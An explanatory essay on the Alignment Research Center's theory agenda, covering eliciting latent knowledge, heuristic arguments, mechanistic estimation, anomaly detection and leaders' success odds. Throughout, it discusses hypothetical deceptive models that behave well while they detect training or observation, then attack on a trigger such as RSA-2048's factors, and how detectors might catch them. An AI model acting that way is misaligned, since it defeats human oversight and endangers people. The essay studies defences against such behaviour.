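# Why the Alignment Research Center pursues a theory agenda it gives about a 10% chance

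## What ARC is betting on and the odds its leaders give

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that do what people intend. Developers make such systems by training neural networks, which are programs with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. An automatic procedure called gradient descent adjusts the weights until the network's outputs score well. The trained network often works, but nobody can tell from its weights why it works, or whether it will keep working in situations that the training never covered. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a small nonprofit looking for a general mathematical way to explain a network's behaviour from its weights. Its researchers want to use these explanations to find and remove misalignment.

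Paul Christiano says he ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI before he founded ARC, and he also advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body. In August 2026 he announced his return as ARC's executive director. Jacob Hilton, who had held that title, stayed on as vice president of research. He has a doctorate in set theory and also worked at OpenAI, according to *Jacob Hilton*, a profile by the research programme MATS. In September 2026 ARC listed five full-time researchers, including Christiano and Hilton. METR's *Paul Christiano* records that a better-known team, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, started inside ARC as ARC Evals and is now a separate organisation; ARC kept the theory work.

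### The diamond and the cameras

The research programme grew out of a thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), in which an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A predictive model works out what the cameras will show if the machinery carries out a given sequence of actions, and a search procedure picks the sequence whose predicted footage looks best to people. But footage that appears to show an undisturbed diamond may show a fake, or come from a camera that someone has tampered with, and a person watching may have no way to tell. The predictive model has to account for the tampering to predict the footage correctly, so that information is somewhere among its internal numbers. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of getting an AI to report such information when people cannot check the report.

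Training the model to answer questions does not solve the problem by itself, because people can reward correct answers only where they can see what happened. On those questions, a model that puts its internal information into words gets the same full reward as a model that predicts what a human viewer would believe and outputs that. The two models give different answers only when the camera footage is misleading, which is when people need the model to tell them what happened.

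ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* outlines a way around this. The method starts with many situations in which the diamond appears safe and really is. The next step is to find out why this particular model, with its particular weights, predicts a steady picture of a diamond in those situations. The reason might be that cameras catch light from a stable arrangement of atoms. Each new situation is then checked to see whether that explanation still accounts for the prediction. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the picture stays the same but the arrangement of atoms does not, so the old explanation fails and the system raises a flag, without anyone having to list the possible tricks beforehand.

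Christiano described a more worrying case in a 2023 conversation with Patel, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*. A model might never harm anyone in training because an internal check always concludes that humans are watching. A true explanation of why it has been harmless has to include that check. Once the check reaches a different conclusion, the explanation no longer holds, even if the model has not yet done anything visibly wrong.

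All of this needs an exact notion of what an explanation is, and ARC did not have one.

### Reasoning that stops short of proof

A mathematical proof is the closest existing thing to the kind of explanation ARC wants. Christiano told Patel that a proof about a network's behaviour would count as a good explanation even if no human could follow it, because it moves step by step from the weights to the behaviour. He also thought proofs about any interesting network were out of reach. ARC therefore wants what it calls a heuristic argument, which has the structure of a proof but a much lower standard of certainty. Such an argument gives an estimate that anyone can later overturn by pointing out something the argument left out.

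Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, took the basic move from number theory. Write E[X] for the average value of a quantity X. To know the average of a product XY exactly, one has to know how X and Y are related. Someone with no such knowledge can still make a default guess:

E[XY] = E[X] · E[Y]

The same guess can be applied to twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A random number between 1 and N is prime with a probability of roughly 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm, and so is the number two places further on. The chance that both are prime is extremely hard to calculate, so the heuristic argument is to multiply the two probabilities. That gives a chance of 1/(ln N)² for each candidate and about N/(ln N)² twin prime pairs up to N. Around 10,000, that is roughly one pair in every hundred numbers.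 The total grows without limit as N grows, so the argument predicts infinitely many pairs, which is the twin prime conjecture.

This estimate needs several corrections. If x is a prime above 2, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Other effects lower the estimate, but the known corrections together raise it by about 30%.

A revision can also overturn an estimate. The same multiplication, applied to neighbours x and x + 1, predicts as many prime pairs as before, again infinitely many. But one of any two neighbours is even, so there cannot be infinitely many such pairs. Christiano and colleagues point out that the argument had given its false conclusion a probability of 1. Its probabilities account for chance but not for facts that nobody has noticed yet. That omission would be a serious weakness in a safety test, though it is only a nuisance in number theory.

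The twin prime conjecture is still unproven. Mathematicians have proved only that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most some larger number. That number fell from 246 to 186 between 31 August and 3 September 2026, with AI systems responsible for most of the drop, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *张益唐孪生素数猜想，被GPT-6破新纪录！北大数学07级苏炜杰：很震撼* (2026). Proving the conjecture would require lowering it to 2, a gap for which mathematicians have long had a heuristic argument of a few lines.

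Mathematicians weigh such arguments by intuition. ARC wants a program that can weigh them, called a heuristic estimator, which takes a quantity and any number of heuristic arguments about it and returns a best guess. Unlike a proof checker, which gives no verdict until it has a complete proof, the estimator always gives an answer and revises it as it receives more arguments. Christiano and colleagues listed six properties that a reasonable estimator should have. For instance, its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates of the parts, and an irrelevant argument should not change its estimates. They knew of no estimator with all six properties.

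### How an explanation can beat counting

The alternative to a heuristic argument about a neural network is sampling, which means running the network many times and counting how often it does something. Sampling requires no understanding of the network. It works well for common behaviour but fails for very rare behaviour.

ARC's *Competing with sampling*, written in 2025, has a small example. Let a second program, a catastrophe detector, inspect every output of a model and raise an alarm if the output would be catastrophic. Suppose that a study of the two programs shows that the alarm goes off only when three conditions all hold, that each condition holds one time in a million, and that the three are independent. The chance of an alarm is then

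10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Counting alarms alone would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knows the structure needs only about three million, a million for each of the three conditions, because they can estimate each condition separately and multiply the results.

These figures are only orders of magnitude. A million runs turn up a one-in-a-million event once on average, and more than a third of the time not at all, so a careful estimate would take several million runs, which is still tiny next to 10¹⁸. The saving depends on being right that the conditions are independent. If they had some hidden tendency to occur together, and the true chance of an alarm was one in ten billion, the estimate would be too low by a factor of a hundred million, and a few million runs would probably not reveal the mistake.

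An estimate of this kind, worked out from a network's structure, is called a mechanistic estimate. It differs from sampling even when both methods use the same runs. Suppose a model outputs 0 or 1, and everything known about its structure suggests an average output of 0, but it outputs 1 on each of a hundred inputs. Sampling extrapolates from those runs to an output of 1 on every input. A mechanistic estimate includes the hundred 1s but stays at 0 for every other input until an argument connects those inputs to the observed ones. ARC wants this counterintuitive behavior because sampling lets us infer that there is some reason for the pattern without learning anything about what it is.

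The explanations do not have to make sense to people. ARC expects that one could be as large and as opaque as the network it explains, and used only by an algorithm. Most interpretability research, by contrast, aims for partial explanations of a network's internals that a human can follow.

Over five years the agenda has grown narrower and easier to test. ELK posed the problem in 2021, and the 2022 paper sought the notion of explanation that a solution seemed to need. In July 2023 Mark Xu, a co-author of both and then a researcher at ARC, discussed the plan with Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP. The plan was to formalise heuristic arguments, use them to detect anomalies, and find them for real networks. In 2025 ARC reorganised its work around a target that experiments can check. Given the same amount of compute, mechanistic estimates should always do at least as well as sampling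 (the matching sampling principle), and much better on networks with a lot of structure. Christiano kept that target when he came back in 2026.

### Two hypotheses

Christiano plans to find explanations for how a powerful network behaves in training, use them to predict how it will behave elsewhere, and build those predictions into a better training objective. In his August 2026 announcement, he wrote that success rests mainly on two hypotheses, and he is far more confident in one than the other.

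The safer hypothesis is that all computational phenomena have good explanations. For example, a simulation of billiard balls might show them drifting to one side of the table when a simple analysis predicted an even spread. Christiano argues that in essentially every such case, people have eventually understood the system well enough for analysis and experiment to agree. Neural networks are the obvious exception, because anyone can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves problems of a given type but nobody can derive that rate from its weights. ARC thinks networks are larger than systems like the billiard balls but not fundamentally different. Christiano calls this philosophically bold but "very likely to be true". The best evidence comes from mathematics, where Christiano and colleagues sampled Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems in number theory and judged that they could find a convincing heuristic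 argument for more than 75% of them. They warned against taking the figure too seriously, and they were grading their own arguments without a formal standard.

The riskier hypothesis is that explanations of neural networks are tractable to find. Christiano claims that explaining a phenomenon should not be much harder than discovering it. Mathematicians both discover and explain things by hand. Gradient descent discovers the inner workings of networks, so it ought to be able to find the explanations too, if anyone knew how to set up the search. ARC would accept a search that uses as much computation as the training itself, doubling the total.

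Christiano conceded to Patel in 2023 that few people share the intuition, but he argued that the comparison has never been fair. Developers use enormous computing power to search for a network, while only a few people try to explain it by examining its parts, because nobody has defined what an automatic search for an explanation should look for. This answers the claim that failure so far proves the task impossible, but it gives no reason to think the two searches are equally hard. In 2026, Christiano's own confidence was "still less than 50-50".

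For years, ARC has seen the main danger as being unable to find explanations. In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, it conceded a good chance that no plan could find them. Xu told Filan that the hardest part was formalising heuristic arguments in a way that makes them findable. Defining them would be easy if they did not have to be findable, because one could just say that they are proofs.

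### What the stated odds refer to

Christiano's headline figure concerns what he calls ARC's "most ambitious goals", and in a footnote he spells them out. All three have to hold:

- ARC can find explanations for the behaviour of trained models automatically and efficiently.
- The methods also work for models trained on real-world data, where ARC has to separate what a model learned about its environment from the workings of its own computation.
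- The explanations give mechanistic estimates of the quality ARC is aiming for, including answers to questions that sampling cannot settle but that should be straightforward for anyone who understood the model.

Several people have put numbers on success, or on something close to it.

| Whose estimate | Date | Odds | What the odds cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu, speaking to Filan | July 2023 | 1 in 7, or about 14% | Everything works out roughly as ARC expects, within about four and a half years |
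| Christiano, speaking to Patel | 2023 | 10–20% | Accurate explanations that serve every application ARC has in mind; no deadline |
| ARC's researchers, as David Matolcsi understood them | 2025 | Usually 10–20% | ARC's ambitious plans succeed |
| Christiano | August 2026 | About 10% | All three goals, before broadly superhuman AI makes ARC's labour obsolete |

The automatic transcript gives Christiano's 2023 figure as "1020 percent", which must be "10, 20 percent", since he went on to call the chance of realising the whole dream quite low. He gave higher odds for intermediate results that would still be useful, but didn't give a number.

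The estimates are similar, but their deadlines differ. Xu's runs to around the start of 2028. Christiano's current deadline is an event that could come before or after that, and his 2023 estimate had no deadline. His move from 10–20% to about 10% therefore need not mean that he has lost confidence, since a tighter definition of success and the added deadline could explain it. Outsiders can't break the 10% into its parts, because "less than 50-50" could mean 45% or 15%. The 10% covers only technical success. Christiano separately expects ARC's work to reduce takeover risk by 0.4 percentage points, from 20% to 19.6%.

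These four opinions are also not independent, because Christiano and Xu developed the agenda together and Matolcsi was reporting what he took to be the usual view among their colleagues. All of them gave judgements rather than calculations. ARC no longer lists Xu as a full-time researcher. Matolcsi, who worked on the theory from October 2023 to January 2025, left because his own estimate is about 0%. He thinks others at ARC would also do something else with their careers if they were as pessimistic as he is. If he is right, estimates from people at ARC will tend to be high, whatever the true chance is.

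## Judging the chance that explanations can be found

Since 2025, ARC has published theorems, test results and failures that anyone can check, so outsiders do not have to rely on these estimates alone. This evidence bears on both of Christiano's hypotheses, that good explanations exist and that a program can find them.

### Why explanations should exist

ARC calls the first hypothesis the no-coincidence principle, a phrase Christiano credits to the mathematician Timothy Gowers. In the version Matolcsi learned at ARC, every surprising mathematical statement has an explanation that, in the right formal language, is not much longer than the statement. A statement is surprising if a quick heuristic estimate would make it seem very unlikely. Michael Winer, a researcher at ARC, applies the principle to networks in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026). He thinks there must be a structural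 reason if a network's average output is many standard deviations away from an estimate that works for random networks.

As evidence that explanations can be found, Christiano points to mathematics and physics, where surprising patterns have nearly always turned out to have a reason. This is decent evidence, but it comes from patterns simple enough for a person to notice and write down. Nobody knows whether the same is true of patterns that take a trillion weights to express.

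Matolcsi gives the Hadamard conjecture as an awkward case for ARC. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions, and the conjecture is that one exists for every size divisible by 4. Matolcsi wrote in 2025 that mathematicians overwhelmingly expected the conjecture to be true, but ARC could not find a simple argument for it. That left ARC more or less committed to the view that the conjecture is either false or has a simple explanation that everyone has missed.

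The multiplication that worked for twin primes gives the wrong prediction here. If one treats the pairs of rows as independent, the expected number of such grids drops below one just past size 40, even after a correction for odd and even counts. But a nineteenth-century construction turns any such grid into one twice the size, which explains why they exist at 64, 128 and every later power of two. ARC needs a similarly short explanation that covers every multiple of 4, and a long case-by-case proof would not provide one.

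Cryptography threatens ARC's plan for neural networks more directly than one hard problem in combinatorics, which would not be enough to defeat it. Winer notes that most cryptographers believe indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This is a way of scrambling a program that would hide everything except its inputs and outputs from anyone with realistic computing power. If someone scrambled a network this way, its behaviour would still have an explanation, but nobody could recover it from the finished weights. ARC's answer is to watch the training run from the start and record each piece of structure as gradient descent adds it. Matolcsi thought the plan could fail if a developer only wanted to adapt an old model whose training ARC had missed.

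### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 ARC turned this belief into a conjecture about estimation. Let M be a type of network with weights θ, and let it take two inputs, a context c and a random input x. For each c, the goal is to estimate the average output over all x. Running the network on 1/ε² random values of x gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output, so a smaller ε means more accuracy at a higher cost. The matching sampling principle, as ARC states it, is that every type of network has an estimator G, and every setting of the weights has an explanation π, at most a constant factor longer than θ, such that for every ε:

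- G takes at most a constant factor more time than 1/ε² runs of the network.
- On average over random contexts, G is at least as accurate as sampling:
  E_c[ (G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x M_θ(c, x))² ] ≤ ε² · E_c[ Var_x M_θ(c, x) ]
- G is mechanistic.

The context prevents cheating, because without it π could contain the answer for G to copy out. ARC also has a "train and explain" version, in which an algorithm running alongside training produces π in about the time that training takes. An explanation has to be found before it can help anyone, so only this version would be much use in practice.

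A circuit of logic gates with 100 input bits illustrates ARC's intuition. Suppose a simple analysis predicts that the circuit outputs 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49%. Sampling would reveal the gap after about 10,000 runs. If the gap arises because several gates share inputs, π can describe the resulting correlation. If instead only ten of the bits matter, and the output happens to be 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations, there is no deeper reason to find, but π can list the ten bits and G has time to check all the combinations.

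The weak spot is the word "mechanistic", which has no formal definition. The older problem of formalising a heuristic estimator, which Christiano and colleagues posed in 2022, was also still unsolved in January 2026. In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) describe ARC's attempt to work around the missing definition and how it ended. They conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always strictly beats sampling, if only by a logarithmic factor. The squared error of sampling falls like 1/m after m runs, so its running total grows without limit, like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …. A better estimator would keep that total finite. If one always existed, ARC could have set the definition aside and had AI systems search for estimators with a finite total.

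After ARC had worked on this for about six months, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, which ARC verified in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The counterexample refutes one version of the conjecture and makes the main version very likely false. The proxy was imperfect anyway, because methods that only spread their sample points more evenly often achieve the same speedup without being mechanistic. Hilton and colleagues call the result a small negative update on the agenda as a whole, which seems fair because the matching sampling principle requires only doing as well as sampling, and the counterexample doesn't refute it. They also think spending about a person-year on the work was a mistake, even given what they knew at the time, because AI systems were predictably close to being able to solve such a formal problem for them.

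### Success on random networks

ARC's best results are for untrained multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), one of the simplest kinds of network. Each layer of an MLP multiplies a list of numbers by a grid of weights and replaces any negative results with zero. ARC fills the grids with random numbers and tries to estimate the network's average output over random inputs. Its method, cumulant propagation, starts from statistics of the inputs, such as their means, variances and correlations, and works out the same statistics for each layer in turn. Tracking correlations among three or more numbers at once takes more computation and usually gives a better estimate.

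For an MLP of fixed depth with n numbers in each layer, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². Hilton (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, reports an algorithm that reaches the same order of accuracy n times faster, in time proportional to n/ε². In experiments on networks with four hidden layers of width 256, ARC's best algorithms beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and in some cases matched its error with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. They did even better on rare outputs, where about as much computation as N sample runs was sometimes enough to estimate probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/N to within 30%.

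These are real gains, and the method achieves them by reading the weights without running the network. But the theorem assumes a fixed depth, and the method performs poorly as networks get deeper.

The White-Box Estimation Challenge exposed this problem. ARC ran the contest in 2026 with AIcrowd, a platform for machine learning competitions, and offered $150,000 in prizes across two main phases. Contestants could use any method to write programs that took the weights of a random MLP and estimated its average outputs within a computing budget. ARC wrote in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

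Phase 1 used networks 256 wide and 32 layers deep. The best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). For Phase 2, the organisers made the networks 1,024 wide and 16 layers deep so that methods like ARC's would be more competitive.

*A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a participant's survey of the public write-ups, shows how estimates become less accurate with depth. When an estimator tracks only means and variances, each layer adds a small error to the mean, and later layers do not shrink it. After 32 layers, the result was about 40 times less accurate than plain sampling. Tracking third-order statistics did not solve the problem. The gain from ARC's own third-order method fell from 46-fold at depth 4 to 1.3-fold at depth 32, where the method was also unstable. The survey covers only published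 methods, and the leading entries, whose errors were roughly a hundred times smaller than those of the best published ones, had no write-up.

Phase 2 closed on 17 October 2026, and AIcrowd bases the final ranking on a rerun with networks that no contestant has seen. A win there for mechanistic methods would be good news for ARC, but weaker evidence than a win in Phase 1 would have been, because the organisers had changed the networks to suit those methods. The Phase 1 result shows that ARC's methods were not yet dependable on deep networks, even untrained ones. It does not refute the matching sampling principle, which says that a good mechanistic estimator exists, because contestants can easily fail to find one in a few weeks.

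### Almost nothing yet on trained networks

A random network has no learned structure, so an estimator for it needs no explanation π. The results above therefore hardly test whether explanations are tractable to find. Hilton compares these results to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be to keep the estimates accurate as training changes the weights, which he expects to be much harder.

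ARC's first serious attempt, in 2025, involved networks with two layers of weights, of which only the second was trained. ARC reported substantial progress but no full solution. It did not expect cumulant propagation to work, because the method saves time by dropping complicated correlations, and training can make those correlations the largest.

AlgZoo, ARC's collection of tiny networks trained on algorithmic tasks, shows how hard explanations are to find. One network, with 432 weights, takes ten numbers and gives the position of the second largest, correctly about 95% of the time. ARC wants to derive that accuracy from the weights, but only partly understands how the network works. After his return, Christiano wrote that "we can't yet succeed even for the simplest networks" and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. He doubts that other interpretability methods can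 meet ARC's standard on these models either.

A model with a trillion weights is more than two billion times larger. Size may matter less than it seems, because ARC wants an automatic method that handles bigger networks by using more computation. Christiano guesses that explaining the small network that evaluates positions in the chess program Stockfish would be about halfway to explaining a language model. But all three goals behind his 10% estimate concern trained models, and ARC has had no complete success with a trained model of any size.

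### What counts as explained

Matolcsi's main doubts concern tasks that are not algorithmic. GPT-2, an early language model, outputs "Obama" after "Barack". The reason lies in American history, and studying the weights will not uncover it. An explanation therefore has to accept the pairing as a brute fact about the training data, which ARC calls an empirical regularity. But someone could then accept "the model behaves nicely whenever we ask it to" as another brute fact, and a deceptive model would pass. Matolcsi saw no principled way to decide which regularities an explanation may accept. He came to think that this question was the one most likely to make the project fail, and that his colleagues kept putting it off.

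He also asked what the search for explanations should focus on. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory connecting the two. By most standards, an explanation that derives both facts from gravity is better than one that treats them separately. But a search that rewarded such connections could use all its effort rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach the part of the model that is planning to deceive someone. The search should therefore stop at what the model itself knows. Matolcsi was unsure whether "what the model itself knows" has a precise meaning, especially for a tiny network that finds the second-largest number in a list.

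Hilton first replied that ARC's best case rested on the more modest goal of developing a theory of heuristic arguments good enough to apply convincingly to neural networks. He said such a theory would probably be useful for something. Matolcsi asked him for a version of that goal that would matter but avoid empirical regularities. After discussing it with others, Hilton conceded that Matolcsi was "basically right" for any realistic use in alignment, since a model worth worrying about will have learned from real data. He still preferred to work out explanations first, because the problem with regularities would then become more concrete, but he now saw a case for doing some of both at the same time.

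Christiano's reply in 2026 is bolder than ARC's position in 2025, when ARC was prepared to leave some logical facts unexplained, such as a queen in chess being worth nine pawns. ARC now intends to explain everything in a purely computational system, and to accept unexplained facts only about data from an unknown source. In chess, the rules and the two programs playing determine how much one program's chances fall when it loses its queen, so ARC's estimator should predict that drop more accurately than playing out a batch of games would.

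Christiano avoids choosing what to explain by replacing the single estimator with a family, G_m(X|π), where X is the quantity being estimated, π is the explanation and m is the computing budget. If X is random, π can be empty. For a trained network, a single π about as large as the network should capture all the structure that training put there and work for typical questions about the network. Endless unimportant details remain, but a larger m can account for more of them and give a finer estimate without changing π.

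For real data, Christiano wants the simplest set of facts that imply the model's performance. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple and takes up a tiny share of the weights. The claim that "this model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself, because stating it means specifying the model, so a search that prefers simple facts would avoid it.

This is a good answer for purely computational systems. ARC no longer has to separate empirical regularities from what it must explain, and it can no longer blame them for a failure on AlgZoo. For models trained on real data, the answer is still mostly not worked out. Christiano admits that somebody still has to decide which facts about the data to learn. He proposes learning whatever is needed to predict the model's training loss, but ARC has not tested this, and Winer wrote in June 2026 that ARC had spent very little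 time thinking concretely about such problems. The first step is also harder, as Christiano acknowledges, because an explanation now has to account for everything the network learned, including the awkward parts it could once skip.

Matolcsi thanked him for the update and said he was no longer close enough to the work to respond. He had said in 2025 that he would be impressed by a single method that explains several networks performing different algorithmic tasks, but ARC does not have one.

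### A critic who partly changed his mind

Dmitry Vaintrob, who spent about three months at ARC on a work trial, left thinking that the agenda was based on a confusion. ARC wanted a single language for statistical arguments and logical proofs. He thought these were separate subjects that both happened to apply to examples like the twin primes, and he saw no reason to expect a joint theory.

A conversation with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson changed his mind by showing him how the no-coincidence principle connects the two. Suppose a circuit outputs zero on every input, which a random function would almost never do. Part of the reason might be statistical, for instance that the output depends on only three of the input bits. Or the circuit might search for counterexamples to the Riemann hypothesis and output zero because there are none. A full explanation would then have to include the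 truth of the hypothesis. A complete account of why circuits do surprising things therefore needs both kinds of reasoning.

Vaintrob now thinks that ARC has found an interesting class of questions and perhaps a missing theory, but he still doubts that the theory can do everything ARC hopes. He expects any sufficiently ambitious version of the principle to fail, because some truths have no proof and the workings of some circuits are hidden by a secret key. His reassessment makes the agenda look more coherent, but it gives little evidence about whether anyone can find explanations for large networks with a practical amount of resources.

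### How ARC would know it had failed

ARC has named some signs of failure. Christiano says that ARC is prepared to give up on a method if it does not scale as well as training itself. That rules out the familiar practice of continuing a research programme on the promise that success on toy models will lead to success on larger ones. Winer admits that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem in which an estimator must use learned structure, and he writes that "continued failure will be a huge red flag".

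In August 2026 Christiano wrote that if ARC's bet is going to fail, there is a significant probability that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months, that is, between February and August 2027. He did not say which missing result would persuade him to stop. Failure to explain the AlgZoo networks is the obvious candidate, because they are tiny and purely computational, and ARC chose them itself.

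## Judging what success would do for safety

Even if ARC learns to explain the networks that developers train, it still has to turn the explanations into safer models. In the plan Winer describes, the structure recorded during training becomes advice for a mechanistic estimator, which uses it to estimate how likely the model is to cause a catastrophe on some range of inputs. The developer then trains the model to lower that estimate.

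The estimator also needs a description of the inputs the model will receive and a precise definition of a catastrophe. ARC usually assumes that a catastrophe detector supplies the definition, but in *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) it admitted that it did not know how to build a good enough detector. One candidate is a weaker, trusted model given far more time to think. It would be too slow to check every output in daily use, but a developer could still use it to define what the estimator should estimate.

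### Why training on behaviour can miss a deceptive model

A deceptive model might behave well only when it detects that it is in training. Ordinary training scores a model on its outputs. If the deceptive model always detects training, it produces the same outputs as an honest model and gets the same score, so gradient descent does not favour the honest one. A heavier penalty for bad behaviour does not help, because neither model misbehaves during training. Developers can also use adversarial training, searching for inputs that make a model misbehave and then training it on them, but this works only if they find such an input.

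A mechanistic estimate could tell a deceptive model from an honest one because it covers inputs that nobody has tried. Suppose the deceptive model mistakes a test for real use once in a billion inputs, and then tries to do harm. The honest model could cause a catastrophe only by accident, which ARC expects to be far rarer because catastrophic actions are complicated. In one of ARC's examples, the detector raises an alarm only when 20 independent warning signs appear at once, each with a probability of 1/100, so the chance of an accidental alarm is 10⁻⁴⁰. A model that intends harm would produce all 20 together, so its chance of an alarm would be close to one in a billion. An estimator could be wrong by a factor of a trillion and still rank the two models correctly, and further training would then use that difference.

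The estimator cannot do this by checking the network one part at a time. Winer points out that no single neuron can be deceptive, because deception depends on how the parts work together. He wants to break a model into pieces that are simple, and independent enough that they "can't conspire".

Christiano says that other approaches depend on small changes to training having a large effect on how a model behaves in new situations. He thinks ARC's methods would probably work even if every competitive way of training produced models that game their training. The main reason to value success so highly is that the explanations would help most where existing methods had failed.

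### Estimating the chance of rare catastrophes

ARC calls the central task low probability estimation. It first tested the idea on language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), which used three small models with one, two and four layers. Wu and Hilton fed each model random tokens (words or pieces of words) of a particular type, such as Spanish text or Python code, and asked how often its top choice for the next token would be a given one. To find the true answers, they ran each model on about four billion inputs of each type. They then picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They limited each estimation method to about 65,000 runs, too few for most of these tokens to be the top choice even once.

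Two of the four methods used importance sampling. Instead of drawing inputs x from their normal distribution p, importance sampling draws them from another distribution q that favours inputs likely to produce the target token t. It then weights each result to correct for the change:

P(output is t) = E_q[ (p(x)/q(x)) · 1(output is t) ]

The last factor is 1 when the model outputs t and 0 otherwise.

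ARC's own method, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), records the network's activations (the numbers passing through it) just before the final step, rather than searching for such inputs. It splits each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent, so any first part can be combined with any second part. That turns 65,000 real samples into about four billion artificial ones. The fourth method, a simple baseline, fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

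Both versions of importance sampling beat QLD, which beat the baseline and plain sampling. Wu and Hilton still preferred to develop methods like QLD, because training a model to lower an importance sampling estimate means finding bad inputs and training on them, which is adversarial training. They also noted that estimation can be easy even when search is hopeless. For example, if a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output, but anyone can estimate that output's probability by treating the hash as random.

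The 2024 ranking is less secure than it looked. Wu and Hilton's score is undefined when a method's estimate is zero, so they first adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer would not have. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the test with a score that can handle zeros. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while QLD tended to overestimate. They also introduced a method that moves through activation space in stages towards the rare event. When the score penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method beat every other method on two of the three models and roughly tied with QLD on the third. When the score penalized underestimates much more, QLD did better than the new method.

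A safety test should probably penalise low guesses more than high ones, so this result favours QLD more than the original did. But QLD overestimated most on the rarest tokens, which matter most here, and nobody knows whether any of this applies to large models. Both QLD and the new method extrapolate from activations in sample runs, so neither is mechanistic by Winer's definition. ARC's results on the rare outputs of random networks are closer to what it wants, but those networks are untrained.

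Even a proof of the matching sampling principle would not be enough to make ARC's estimates useful for safety. Suppose a catastrophe has a probability of 10⁻¹² and the budget is a million runs. Sampling then has a typical error of about 10⁻⁹. An estimator that always returned zero would be off by only 10⁻¹², so it would be more accurate than sampling while missing the danger entirely. ARC's estimates have to be much better than the principle guarantees, as the third of Christiano's goals requires.

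Matolcsi (2025), in *Low Probability Estimation*, worries most about whether the method can work at all. He imagines giving ChatGPT ten random words from the dictionary and trying to estimate the probability that it writes at least 100 words ending in "I want to kill you". A story could reach that ending in countless ways, and he cannot see how anyone would add up their probabilities. ARC's usual reply was that it only has to know the probability as well as the model does. Matolcsi spent a year at ARC trying to understand what that meant and still could not explain it. If it means the probability that a scheming model itself assigns to seeing its signal to attack, then extracting that number is the old ELK problem.

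A better reply, in ARC's 2024 post, is that an estimator only has to detect conditions under which a model would cause a catastrophe on purpose, not predict accidents. This makes the ChatGPT example less damaging. But detecting such conditions in a model that writes long texts and uses outside tools is still far beyond these experiments, which involved single tokens.

An accurate estimate might not help either. In an old example from Christiano, a model behaves well until it is shown the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored, and then it attacks. A random guess at a 1,024-bit factor would be right about once in 10³⁰⁸ tries, so even a perfect estimate of the risk would be almost zero. In 2023 ARC suggested training on the logarithm of the probability, which makes very small values count for more. But if the model has any more likely route to catastrophe,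 that route makes up nearly all of the total probability, and training has almost no effect on the RSA-2048 trigger. Matolcsi writes that ARC acknowledges the problem and, as far as he knows, has no solution. Hilton named it as one of the objections that concerned him most.

### Flagging good behaviour with an unusual cause

The other application, mechanistic anomaly detection, would check each output as the model produces it. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested simple versions of the idea, mostly at the research group EleutherAI, in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer correctly when a prompt contained one of 16 names such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained one of 16 others such as Bob. The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with names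 from the first group, then had to spot the faulty rule on harder questions with new names.

Johnston and colleagues measured how often a detector gave a random Bob-like question a higher anomaly score than a random Alice-like one. Guessing gives 50%. The best detector given only trusted examples averaged 85% on Mistral and 76% on Llama. Detectors also given unlabelled test questions reached 94% and 79%. Scores on arithmetic were often nearly perfect, but when Llama classified texts as positive or negative, detectors averaged only 53%, even though the model had learned to treat the names differently. No detector worked across all models and tasks.

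An earlier version of the test used only two names and was mostly easier, probably because detectors could pick up on the name itself. A good score can therefore come from a superficial clue that a real deception would not provide. The experiment mainly shows that looking for unusual activations, as these detectors do, is a simpler but unreliable substitute for ARC's approach. The poor scores are only weak evidence against that approach, because ARC wants to check whether the explanation of a model's normal behaviour still holds.

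Matolcsi (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, argues that ARC may have no good way to define the "usual reason" for a behaviour. Suppose robbers attack the vault with a swarm of tiny robots, and the AI saves the diamond by building its own swarm. Nothing like this happened in training, so a narrow definition would raise a false alarm, and might raise another whenever a robber brought a new type of drill. A broad definition would fail to flag a scheming model that behaved well in training to gain power later, because when it turns on people it is still doing whatever helps it gain power.

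This is his strongest point about anomaly detection, because more computing power would not solve the problem. ARC could reply that the model's check on whether humans are watching gives a new result on the day of the betrayal. But many harmless checks also give new results in new situations, and ARC has not said how a detector would distinguish them from that one.

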